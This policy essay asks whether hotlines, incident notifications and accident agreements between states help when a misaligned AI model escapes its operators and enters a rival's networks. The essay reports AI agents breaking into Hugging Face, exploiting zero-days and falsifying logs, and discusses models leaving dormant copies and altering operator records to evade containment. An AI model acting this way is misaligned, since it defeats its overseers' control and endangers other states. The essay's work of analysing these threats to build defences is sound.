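# Do military AI confidence-building measures protect against misaligned AI systems?

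## Confidence-building measures, misaligned systems and the test case

A confidence-building measure is a step short of arms control, such as a hotline, a notice or a shared rule, that rival states use to reduce the chance of misreading each other. The United States and the Soviet Union began adopting them after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the term entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975. Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and some AI companies have proposed similar steps for military AI, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The older measures and most of the newer proposals are meant to keep governments out of a war that none of them wants.

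An AI system might also pursue aims that no government gave it, and do so across a border. Governments developed hotlines and notices to deal with people misjudging one another, and it is not obvious how much these measures help when an AI system acts without any government's direction.

### Why distrustful rivals adopt them

Confidence-building measures require much less of states than arms control, which requires them to stop developing, fielding or using some weapon. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the measures as voluntary and flexible. A state can adopt one alone, with a single rival or in a large group, and the measure does not resolve the root causes of the conflict.

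Parties to confidence-building measures need a common interest, but they need not trust each other at the outset. Armed rivals usually have at least one such interest. Each may be ready to fight for something it considers vital, but neither gains from a war started by a radar fault or a misunderstood manoeuvre. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre base their argument on this point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that the Cold War superpowers accepted that war might come, but wanted to ensure that it would start only by deliberate decision.

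Voluntary measures are also easier for governments to adopt than treaties. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, points out that a government stakes less of its credibility on a voluntary measure, bargains with fewer parties and can change or drop the measure later. Some rules also need almost no enforcement. If a driver announces that he will keep to the right, drivers coming the other way have a good reason to do the same.

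Confidence-building measures require little of states, but this also makes them weak. Puscas lists the usual failures: states apply a measure selectively, use it to deceive, or abandon it when domestic politics change. Measures also depend on shared interests. The CNAS paper gives the example of cyberspace, where the United States, China and Russia have no clearly shared interest in how states behave, which has made rules hard to write. This matters for AI because a system that escaped control would travel through computer networks.

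### The proposals for military AI

The proposals began with worries about machine learning in ordinary military use: learned systems can fail abruptly outside the conditions of their training, competition tempts militaries to cut testing short, and nobody can recall a drone that has lost its radio link, even if politicians have since agreed to a ceasefire. Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney asked in 2020 whether confidence-building measures had a role in this area, and the CNAS paper made the case in detail a year later. UNIDIR opened its own project in 2022, and in 2023 the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop extended the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz restated the argument for rivals, writing that even the United States and China share an interest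 in preventing an accident from setting off an escalatory spiral.

These authors classify the measures in different ways. Horowitz borrows an older scheme from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, which gives inspections and observers their own category. Inspection has a smaller role in AI because an observer can count tanks but cannot see a drone's programming from outside. The measures that governments and researchers have proposed for military AI fit more easily into four groups.

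The CNAS paper suggests direct communication channels between militaries as one confidence-building measure. If a navy sends an autonomous vessel into waters that a rival also patrols, the navy can use the channel to explain beforehand how the vessel will behave, and the rival can use it to ask what the vessel is doing.

Another group of confidence-building measures covers notification and incident sharing. Participants in the workshop recorded by Shoker and colleagues wanted a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, modelled on the accident and near-miss reports shared in aviation and healthcare. They also discussed a response body like the emergency teams that handle cybersecurity incidents. They could not settle which model behaviours would count as an incident.

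Another group of measures sets rules of behaviour or requires human control. The best-known is the "international autonomous incidents agreement" proposed by Horowitz and Scharre and modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels act near rival forces and require states to consult each other when something goes wrong. Other states could check compliance to some degree by watching what a drone does, even when they cannot read its code. This group also includes pledges to keep humans in charge, most importantly the proposal that nuclear powers promise human control over every launch decision.

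The last group of measures is exchanges on testing. The CNAS paper proposes international standards for how militaries test and evaluate AI systems before fielding them. It also raises the objection that a rival who learns to test better will field better weapons.

### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a model a goal that poorly matches the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from good training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect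 a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In this sense, a system's "aims" are steady tendencies in its behaviour, whether or not it has an inner life. The report defines even deception by a system's outputs and their effects.

Loss of control is a narrower and graver condition. The report defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. This would require capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The report distinguishes loss of control from the unwanted behaviour that existing models already show. It also notes that experts disagree deeply about the risk. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible,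 while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

Misalignment and loss of control overlap, but either can occur without the other. A developer who can still easily switch off a misbehaving model has a misaligned system but has not lost control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that misalignment is only one of several routes to loss of control.

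Some definitions of loss of control set a lower bar. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect it from open sources, cites one from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, under which control is lost when a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return it to a safe state. The study treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. The stricter definition is more useful for relations between states, because whether one government can manage alone depends largely on how hard the system is to recover.

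The literature calls loss of control passive when people hand important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or excessive faith in it, and active when AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on active loss of control that is "unintentional", meaning that no person intended it. This is the danger at issue for confidence-building measures.

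### Four causes of a crisis

If a government discovers that a rival's machines have fired on its forces or broken into its networks, at least four explanations are possible.

The rival may have acted deliberately but with a limited purpose, and the government may be mistaking it for a larger one. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act looks more threatening to the other than the first side intended.

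An incident may result from a malfunction, as in Puscas's example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace while tensions are high. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a warning that if a military AI system causes an accident and the other side mistakes it for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult.

A person may have acted without authority, such as an officer who exceeded his orders or an engineer who had the right passwords and acted alone. Horowitz and Scharre note that political leaders have never had perfect command of their own forces. Their example is the Battle of New Orleans, which troops fought after a treaty had ended the War of 1812, because news travelled slowly. Those troops weren't disobeying orders, but their leaders still lacked full control over them.

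Or an AI system may have been pursuing aims of its own.

Malfunctions and misaligned systems are less distinct than the list suggests. The CNAS paper already describes machines that work exactly as programmed and still do what no commander would have wanted, which is close to a misspecified goal. A practical way to tell the two apart is to look at what happens when people try to stop the machine. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once someone breaks the connections that sustain it, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts and works against the response.

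Most writing on military AI treats the danger as escalation and rarely mentions the fourth cause. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, UNIDIR's 2023 risk map, sorts the dangers to global security into miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. It includes specification problems, one of the technical roots of misalignment, but places them among safety flaws that matter to peace mainly because they can cause malfunctions and miscalculations. Shoker and colleagues name three sources of danger: AI systems malfunction, leaders or operators use them badly, or unpredictable algorithms blur the signals that states send each other. Horowitz and Scharre assume that autonomous systems "will simply follow their programming". Horowitz's later article sets aside artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own methods for new problems.

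There were good reasons for this. In 2021 no military system could interpret a broad instruction, let alone pursue a plan of its own against resistance. Escalation is also a danger without misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a crisis can grow out of automated systems, incomplete information and people under pressure to respond, even if no AI chooses conflict.

But this framing determines what counts as a remedy. If the harm to be avoided is a war that starts from an error, the remedy is to correct a government's mistaken belief with better information. A government can explain an act that was misread, test systems beforehand and promptly admit malfunctions, or disavow a rogue officer and remove him from command. All three remedies appear in some form among the four families.

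A system pursuing its own aims departs from this picture in two ways. It could keep doing harm even if both governments understood the situation perfectly. It might also degrade the information the governments rely on, since the capabilities that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* associates with loss of control include deception and the evasion of oversight. How much this matters will differ between measures, and only a specific case can show the differences.

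### The test case

A model built in one state (the originating state) leaves the environment its operators authorised and enters networks in a rival state (the affected state). No government ordered this, and the originating government does not know about it at first. The affected state sees an intrusion that seems to trace back to its rival and has to work out what happened.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm of this kind may occur in a different country from the one where the system was built. It also reproduces a count of notable AI models from 2024, in which 64.5 per cent came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China. These two countries are therefore the most likely origins of such a system, and they are also each other's chief rivals.

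The case may begin below the threshold for loss of control, since the developer may still be able to end it on the first day by shutting down a few servers. It becomes a loss of control if copies of the model persist where nobody can remove them without unacceptable losses.

In the civilian variant, the model is a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) run by a private company. The company will probably learn of the escape before its government does, and the networks the model reaches may belong to banks, hospitals or cloud providers. Proposals for military AI contain little about this variant. Shoker and colleagues considered commercial models and the firms that make them, but left cyber risks out of scope because other forums, including a United Nations expert group, already dealt with state conduct in cyberspace.

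In the military variant, armed forces have embedded the model in a command or weapon system. Products of this general sort existed by 2023, when Shoker and colleagues cited examples from Palantir and Scale AI. Here the government is the operator, the system is secret, and whatever the model does will look like an act of state. The model may also hold permissions that no civilian product has. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which covers wars not fought directly between great powers, hypothesizes that conflict makes armed forces more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them risky powers, in conditions where people struggle to notice and correct the misalignment. It acknowledges that the evidence for these mechanisms is thinner than for escalation between great powers.

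Both variants run through five stages:

1. Prevention covers whatever keeps the model from leaving its authorised environment, from tests before deployment to limits on what it can reach.
2. Detection means that someone, in either state, notices a system acting outside its authorisation.
3. Attribution means establishing who or what carried out the attack, and whether anyone ordered it.
4. Notification means that one government tells the other what it knows.
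5. Containment means stopping the system from acting and spreading, and making sure that it stays stopped.

The order can vary, since the affected state may detect the intrusion and start to contain it long before anyone has attributed it. Gruetzemacher gives a sequence close to standard American guidance for computer security incidents, from detection through verification and response to recovery. It has no separate steps for attribution between states or for notification, and he leaves geopolitics aside. But he notes that stopping a system entrenched in several countries would require either coordination between them or action by one state on another's territory without consent. He also warns that a system may leave dormant copies that could become active again once the authorities relax their measures, so containment here includes removing the threat as well as halting it.

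A misaligned AI system can lead to two kinds of harm. Direct damage is what the system itself does, such as disabling a hospital network or firing a missile battery, regardless of how governments respond. Escalation damage is what governments do when they mistake the system's acts for each other's. Either kind can occur almost entirely without the other. A model might cripple a power grid while both governments know what is happening and neither blames the other, in which case all the damage is direct. It might also break into an early-warning network, alter nothing, and cause harm only if the affected state concludes that its rival is preparing a first strike and fires.

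## What hotlines and notifications assume about who is acting

A hotline is a standing line that two governments can use to reach each other in a crisis. A notification is a message one government sends another because a certain kind of event has happened or is about to happen, usually under a rule they agreed beforehand. The best-known models of both come from the United States and the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats in Washington used to send their messages home by commercial telegraph, until the Hotline Agreement of 1963 gave the two countries' leaders a direct link. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 added reports of accidents with nuclear weapons and warnings of planned missile launches. Ruhl (2024) proposes both agreements as models for AI in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare.

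The people who negotiated hotlines and notification agreements could assume that any incident that needed explaining was either a government's own act or an accident that its own officers could investigate. In an accident such as a bomb falling from an aircraft, the equipment does not conceal what happened from the investigators.

### What a call or a notice needs

One of Ruhl's examples suits the old model well. An American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants China's armed forces to know that nobody intended whatever the machine is doing. For the message to do any good, four conditions have to hold:

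- Somebody on the American side knows what happened.
- The American government has a reason to tell.
- The Chinese side believes the message.
- The Chinese side can do something that stops the harm.

Most of these conditions can be met when a drone strays. The operators notice that the link has dropped, and admitting a fault is less damaging than a naval clash. The worst harm would come from a Chinese commander's reaction, so he can prevent it by holding fire. Even in this case, though, the Chinese side might not believe the Americans. It has to take their word that no pilot was flying the drone, because a rival cannot check a drone's software from a distance, as Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, notes from a 2023 workshop, also points out.

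Ruhl also recounts a reported 2020 call in which General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told his worried Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Such a promise has some value because a US attack would require orders that Milley would know about, but nobody can make the same promise about a model that acts without orders.

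### The hotline in the test case

In a crisis between governments, a leader can use a hotline to ask the other side for restraint before anything happens. A hotline does nothing to keep a misaligned system inside its authorised environment, because the system is not party to any agreement and there is nobody at the other end of the line to ask for restraint.

Once the model has escaped, the hotline becomes more useful, and its first use may be to tell the originating state that it has a problem. A model that has hidden its activity from its operators may still leave signs on the networks it enters, so the affected state may be the first to notice. Its call will help only if the person who answers can quickly find out which company or military unit to ask. Elmgren and Koh argue that the existing US–China lines lack people with the expertise to judge what an AI incident means (*A U.S.-China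 Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank). The defence line also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and China has left calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered in past crises.

Attribution is harder. The affected state will ask whether the intrusion came from its rival, and the rival may not know. A government can question commanders when soldiers are the suspects, but when the suspect is an AI system, it has to rely on the operator's records, which the system may have altered. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state-funded broadcaster VOA, cites Reuters as reporting that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

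The affected state cannot tell who is acting by watching the machine, either. Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, lists "malicious AI" among the technical failures that could begin a military crisis. She also points out that to other states, a technical failure and a government decision both appear as something an AI-enabled platform did. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Straits Times article about proposals by Sisson and a Chinese colleague, experts warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A company could easily need longer than that to find out which of its models was running where.

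At the notification stage, the hotline works as intended if somebody has something to report. At the containment stage, its usefulness depends on where the model is running. If the model is still on a company's servers in the originating state, the affected state can call a government that can probably have the model switched off. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, described the use of one such power in July 2026, when a US export-control directive made the AI company Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer.

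An order of that kind does not reach copies the model has placed on machines elsewhere. If those machines are in the affected state, only that state can clean them, and it needs technical details from its rival to do so, such as a list of the compromised machines. Leaders cannot easily pass on such a list in a telephone call.

### Notifications in the test case

Some proposed notices would come before anything goes wrong. Ruhl suggests that an AI incidents agreement could require each country to tell the other about major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. In a response published with Sisson's article, Colin Kahl proposes notice of exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems.

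Advance notice works well for missiles because they fly roughly as announced. Another article in Lawfare points out that Russia went on sharing information about its missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine, which gave Washington at least one reassuring sign. Notice of a training run is less informative because even the developer does not yet know what the model will be able to do. Shoker and colleagues note that the capabilities of foundation models often come to light only in testing after training. The notice cannot keep the model contained, but it might later help a state affected by an intrusion list possible explanations.

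A government can give notice of an incident only after someone detects it. In the civilian variant, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government, and officials then have to decide that the matter is serious enough to tell a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor visibility at home could itself cause confusion. They would set up the channel anyway, because building one takes time and the risks are growing quickly. That seems reasonable, but until the domestic rules exist, the channel will carry only what companies volunteer, and the incidents of 2026 give some indication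 of how long companies can take to report.

The originating government also needs a reason to disclose the incident. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to join security arrangements that expose too much about their capabilities. A notice about an escaped model would reveal what the model can do, how it got past its operators and, in the military variant, the existence of a secret programme. The government is therefore tempted to stay silent as long as the rival hasn't noticed the intrusion. Once the rival finds it, fear of retaliation gives the government a strong reason to explain itself, but the explanation then sounds like an excuse. An early notice would be far more convincing, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it before anybody had seen it.

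The purpose of a notice determines what its recipient has to do. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, relaying Reuters in September 2026, describes a proposed system with two kinds of message. One government could tell the other that an autonomous system had done something easily mistaken for an attack, or warn it of a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. An explanation of an apparent attack is meant to prevent escalation damage, and the recipient only has to believe it and hold back. A warning about a rogue AI concerns direct damage, and it is useful only if the recipient can find the system and remove it.

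A government giving such a warning would therefore have to tell network defenders how to recognise the system, which accounts and machines it has used, and whether it has copied itself. The government would be reluctant to share this information because a rival would also learn about the model from it.

Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel to factual, technical information of this kind. They rule out using it for attribution and would send clearly adversarial incidents to other mechanisms. This restriction may help keep the channel out of political quarrels, but it assumes that the two governments can already tell an adversarial incident from an accident. In the test case, the affected state cannot do so when it most needs to talk. Sun Chenghao, another respondent to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical means of distinguishing real system failures from deliberate hostile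 acts. Such a channel would be much harder to build, but it comes closer to what the affected state needs.

### When the line is a target

Crisis lines have always had to survive accidents and war damage. An AI system that breaks into networks could also cut the line or send messages that seem to come from the other government. If the line goes dead at a tense moment, one government may think the other is refusing to talk. A forged message could be worse, since it might contain a threat that no government made or a reassurance that leads the affected state to stop investigating.

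To protect against synthetic media, Kahl proposes that the United States and China promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate each other's official communications, and that they agree on procedures for verifying text and voice. A misaligned system has made no such promise, so the promise offers no protection against it. The verification procedures would still work because they test the message and do not depend on the sender's good faith.

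The best-developed design for a more secure line is CATALINK, a proposed hotline for the leaders of nuclear-armed states. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute and two partner organisations, described it as an addition to existing hotlines and called for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes the current version. A leader types a message into a plain device called the Puck, which should deliver it within minutes. A second component, the Broker, selects the route. One option is an always-on mesh network that uses several wavelengths, so the line still works if one is lost.

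The institute wants such a line to be secure against espionage, resilient in accidents and war, and trusted by the states that use it. No nuclear power would rely on equipment that a rival had built, so CATALINK's code is open for anyone to inspect, each state would build its own devices through its own suppliers, and mathematical proofs would show that the hardware and software do what their designers intended.

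The designers had nuclear crises between governments in mind, but simplicity also helps against a capable AI system, because a device that runs very little code has fewer flaws to exploit. Just Security's August 2026 article *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that the models in the Hugging Face incident found and exploited many "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws not yet known to the software's makers.

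CATALINK's developers are still working on the technology and looking for governments to support it. The Institute for Security and Technology says that nobody has yet attempted a hotline secure and trusted enough for every nuclear-armed state. Even a perfect hotline would deliver only what the sender believes. If an AI model has falsified the records that an official relies on, the message will be wrong even though it really comes from that official.

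### How much a denial changes

A better hotline does less to secure belief in the message than to secure the other conditions. Simple arithmetic shows why, though the numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that the affected state thinks it 70 per cent likely that its rival ordered the intrusion. The rival telephones and denies it. A guilty government might deny everything, but it might also say nothing, or make threats, so let the chance of a denial be 50 per cent if the rival did order the intrusion. If it did not, let the chance be 90 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, then gives:

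P(ordered | denial) = P(denial | ordered) × P(ordered) ÷ [P(denial | ordered) × P(ordered) + P(denial | not ordered) × P(not ordered)]

= (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.35 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.56

The affected state still thinks its rival is probably guilty.

Suppose the rival sends evidence instead, which an innocent government could produce 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 5 per cent of the time. The calculation becomes 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.27), and the affected state's belief falls to about 11 per cent. The evidence lowers that belief more than a denial does because an innocent government is 18 times as likely as a guilty one to produce the evidence, but only 1.8 times as likely to issue a denial.

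The same formula shows how much the line itself contributes:

| What the affected state receives | Chance if the rival ordered the intrusion | Chance if it did not | Resulting belief that the rival ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A denial on a secure line | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| A denial on an insecure line, where one message in five is a forged denial | 60% | 92% | 60% |
| No denial, although the line works | 50% | 10% | 92% |
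| Evidence that is hard to fake | 5% | 90% | 11% |

Securing the line lowers the affected state's suspicion by about four percentage points in this example, and verifiable evidence lowers it by another 45. The line is still useful because a government that has done nothing wrong can answer it. If the line works and the rival says nothing, suspicion rises to 92 per cent, so such a government should answer. An AI system that cut the line could raise suspicion just as much if the affected state mistook the dead line for a refusal to answer.

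Suppose also that the affected state will retaliate if it thinks its rival is more likely guilty than not. A bare denial then prevents retaliation only if the state's initial suspicion was between 50 and about 64 per cent, while the evidence prevents it anywhere between 50 and about 95 per cent. Money and diplomatic effort will therefore usually do more if spent on evidence that a rival can check than on the hotline.

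A misaligned system makes both the denial and the evidence harder to supply. A careful government that had ordered nothing might want a day to question its own agencies and companies before denying anything. If this caution lowers the chance of a denial in the first hour from 90 to 50 per cent, an innocent government is no more likely to deny than a guilty one, and the affected state's suspicion stays at 70 per cent. The originating state can supply evidence only if it has found out what its model did. If the model has hidden its actions so well that an innocent government can produce the evidence only 20 per cent of the time, the affected state will usually receive none, and its suspicion will rise slightly, to about 73 per cent.

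It is also unclear what evidence would be so hard to fake. Nuclear arms control could rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did so by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted, and experts on both sides could check the measurements against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, and the methods for reading a neural network's internal workings are not yet mature enough to give proof that all experts would accept.

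Records are the obvious substitute. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs for AI systems that carry out cyber operations for the US government. These logs would be harder for a model to falsify, but a rival could still suspect the government of having faked them.

The originating state could also offer evidence that a guilty government could supply but would not want to, by telling the affected state where the intruder's copies are and how to remove them. A government that had ordered the intrusion would wreck its own operation by handing over a complete list. The affected state could check each item on its own networks, removing the system as it did so. This too requires the originating government to know where the copies are.

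### The rogue model as an excuse

If governments learn to accept that a model can act on its own, a government that ordered an attack can blame a model for it. This excuse is already plausible. Just Security describes how OpenAI's agents attacked other companies even though OpenAI had never intended it and had tried to contain them. The article also says that states and companies will inevitably use capable AI systems for deliberate attacks, and cites Anthropic's claim that a China-linked group used its model Claude for espionage with very little human input. A victim's investigators may find much the same traces whether or not anyone ordered the attack. The Carnegie Endowment warns that the boundary between AI-assisted and autonomous operations is blurring.

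The Al Habtoor Research Centre imagines such a dispute after somebody uses widely available AI tools for an attack that leaves no clear signature. The accused state denies everything and calls attribution in cyberspace inherently unreliable. Each side then interprets the event according to its own assumptions, and neither has evidence good enough to change the other's mind.

In the Bayesian example, a convenient excuse makes a guilty government more likely to deny the attack. If guilty governments blame a rogue model 90 per cent of the time, as often as innocent ones deny the attack, the affected state learns nothing from the claim and its suspicion remains at 70 per cent. A government that really had lost control of a model would then be unable to reduce that suspicion by saying so, because other governments lie.

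False denials can also become less likely. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that the two countries consult after each incident and review what happened. A government that expected the review to expose a lie might lie less often. If the chance that a guilty government would issue a denial fell from 50 to 20 per cent, a denial would lower suspicion from 70 per cent to about 34 per cent. But to catch lies, the review would need verifiable evidence, which is scarce.

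Some cases will be neither simply "ordered" nor simply "not ordered". A government might send an AI agent to spy on one network and find that the agent has disabled another. Just Security warns that agents assigned to attack real targets could go out of control in this way and draw two states into a military confrontation. The government could truthfully say that it never ordered the damage, but explaining itself would mean admitting the espionage. An outsider might also be responsible. The newsletter TechLetters calls misattribution, in which a third party uses a model to fake a state's operation, the underrated risk among those a US–China hotline might cover. Disproving a "rogue AI" story would therefore not prove to the affected state that the rival government is guilty.

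### The case for a line that cannot stop the system

The Lawfare article makes a good case for building the hotline despite all this. Ruhl treats it as one of several layers of defence. Prevention will sometimes fail, and governments then need a way to respond at the highest level within minutes. He wants the line to cover civilian as well as military systems, because the most advanced civilian models could also cause a catastrophe. The hotline would cost little, since the two countries could agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they already have. It would also avoid the dispute over American chip export controls.

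His example for civilian AI is a model trained by a leading laboratory in a third country. China learns that the model has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to avert a catastrophe together. This is close to loss of control, and a hotline would plainly help. But the example is easier than the test case. Neither government suspects the other of having built the model, so the warning is easy to believe, and neither has a secret to protect by keeping quiet. Both advantages disappear when the model comes from China or the United States.

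Ruhl admits that the effectiveness of hotlines is hard to measure, because most crisis communications are classified and we can't see how past crises would have gone without them. He also says that a hotline is useless unless both sides use it, which China has not always done.

The more basic objection is that a hotline call does not stop the AI system. Two leaders might speak immediately, believe each other completely and agree that no one ordered the intrusion, while the model continued to disable hospital networks. Their call would prevent damage from escalation but not the direct damage from the intrusion.

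Escalation may well do more damage than the AI system does directly. A model that cripples a power grid does terrible damage, but a nuclear war started by a mistaken belief about who crippled it would do far more. For models that can only do harm on the scale of a grid failure, preventing such a war is the most valuable thing any measure could achieve, and a hotline directly helps. The comparison is less certain if a system could do harm on the scale that the most worried experts describe. Its direct damage might then exceed anything that governments did to each other, and a hotline that only calmed the governments would leave most of the danger in place.

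Even then, the two governments would probably need to be talking to each other to contain the system. Kahl argues that the United States and China share an interest in keeping very powerful AI systems under human control, and should explore cooperation on loss-of-control scenarios. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries in September 2026 to discuss loss of control despite their lack of trust. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) report raising the same concern with Chinese counterparts in spring 2026. A second Carnegie Endowment article (2026) argues similarly that neither government alone can contain the most extreme cases of people misusing AI.

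A former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk recalls that earlier US–China talks often turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues, but still regards talking as the first step. If a model escaped, not talking would be worse, because a government that believes its rival has attacked it will cut connections to that rival and distrust its technical advice, including advice that would help find the remaining copies of the model.

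## What the record of hotlines and accident agreements shows

Governments have decades of experience with hotlines and accident agreements but very little with AI incidents. Most of the precedents come from four agreements: the US–Soviet hotline of 1963, the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and the convention on nuclear accidents that states adopted after Chernobyl in 1986. Their relevance to the test case depends on whether each covered events that no government had ordered, and whether governments used it when something went wrong.

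### The 1963 hotline

The first hotline used teleprinters, not telephones. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), messages went by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government prepared the code tapes for its own messages and handed them to the other's embassy. An intruder could have cut the connection but would have found it very hard to forge a message, because the tapes never travelled over the circuit. An AI system cannot reach tapes carried in a diplomatic bag, so the same precaution would help against one.

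The memorandum provides for use of the link "in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that listing the situations in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, although they had in mind military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. An accidental or unauthorised launch would have qualified. Kennedy (1963) welcomed the link as a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

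The American history that accompanies the text of the hotline agreement names two uses, both during wars in the Middle East. In 1967 Washington used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, and the line was used again in 1973. The fleet was acting under orders that the president knew. These episodes are good evidence that a hotline can stop one government from misreading another, but they provide little evidence about events that surprise both governments.

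The memorandum requires each government to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but it does not require anyone to call or answer.

In 1987 the two countries added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange arms control notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the centers can also send messages unrelated to any particular treaty, and that their staff test the line every two hours by contacting their counterparts. Such testing takes little effort, and it makes a dead line harder to mistake for a refusal to talk. If the staff were in contact two hours ago and the line is now silent, both sides have reason to suspect a fault or an intruder. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have proved valuable, but concede that it is difficult to measure how much they reduce risk.

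### The duty to report unexplained incidents

The 1971 agreement comes much closer to the test case. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the negotiators worried about technical malfunction, human failure and unauthorised action. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war.

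The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of the agreement for AI. It means a government must send a notice even if it does not yet know what has happened. The government does not have to determine first whether the incident was hostile or accidental, as Elmgren and Koh's channel would require, because the duty depends on the danger, whatever its cause. An AI agreement could likewise require a government to report a system acting outside its authorisation, even before establishing whether a person, a fault or the system's own aims caused it.

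Article 3 requires each side to tell the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war. If a model broke into an American or Russian early-warning network, this rule would on its face cover the intrusion, whoever or whatever was responsible. It therefore covers cases where the affected state is the first to notice. However, the United States and Russia are the only parties to the agreement, so it does not bind China.

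Article 2 also requires the side whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. This was a reasonable requirement in 1971, since the owner of a warhead knows how it works and can usually find it.

It is harder to say how well the agreement has worked. The State Department's history mentions no case of either side reporting an accidental or unauthorised incident under Article 2. Both governments had reasons to keep such a report secret, so the lack of public examples proves little. The agreement is good evidence that bitter rivals will accept a duty to report events they did not order, but much weaker evidence that they will fulfil that duty when it is embarrassing. They also accepted it only for incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation, so it would not cover a model that disabled a hospital network.

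A later agreement mentions networks. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, explains that the two countries agreed in 1989 on how to prevent four kinds of dangerous activity between their forces. One is interfering with command and control networks in a way that is hazardous to the other side. This sounds much like part of the test case, but the agreement applies only to the two countries' armed forces. It might cover a model that an army had deployed, but it would not cover a company's model that broke into the same network.

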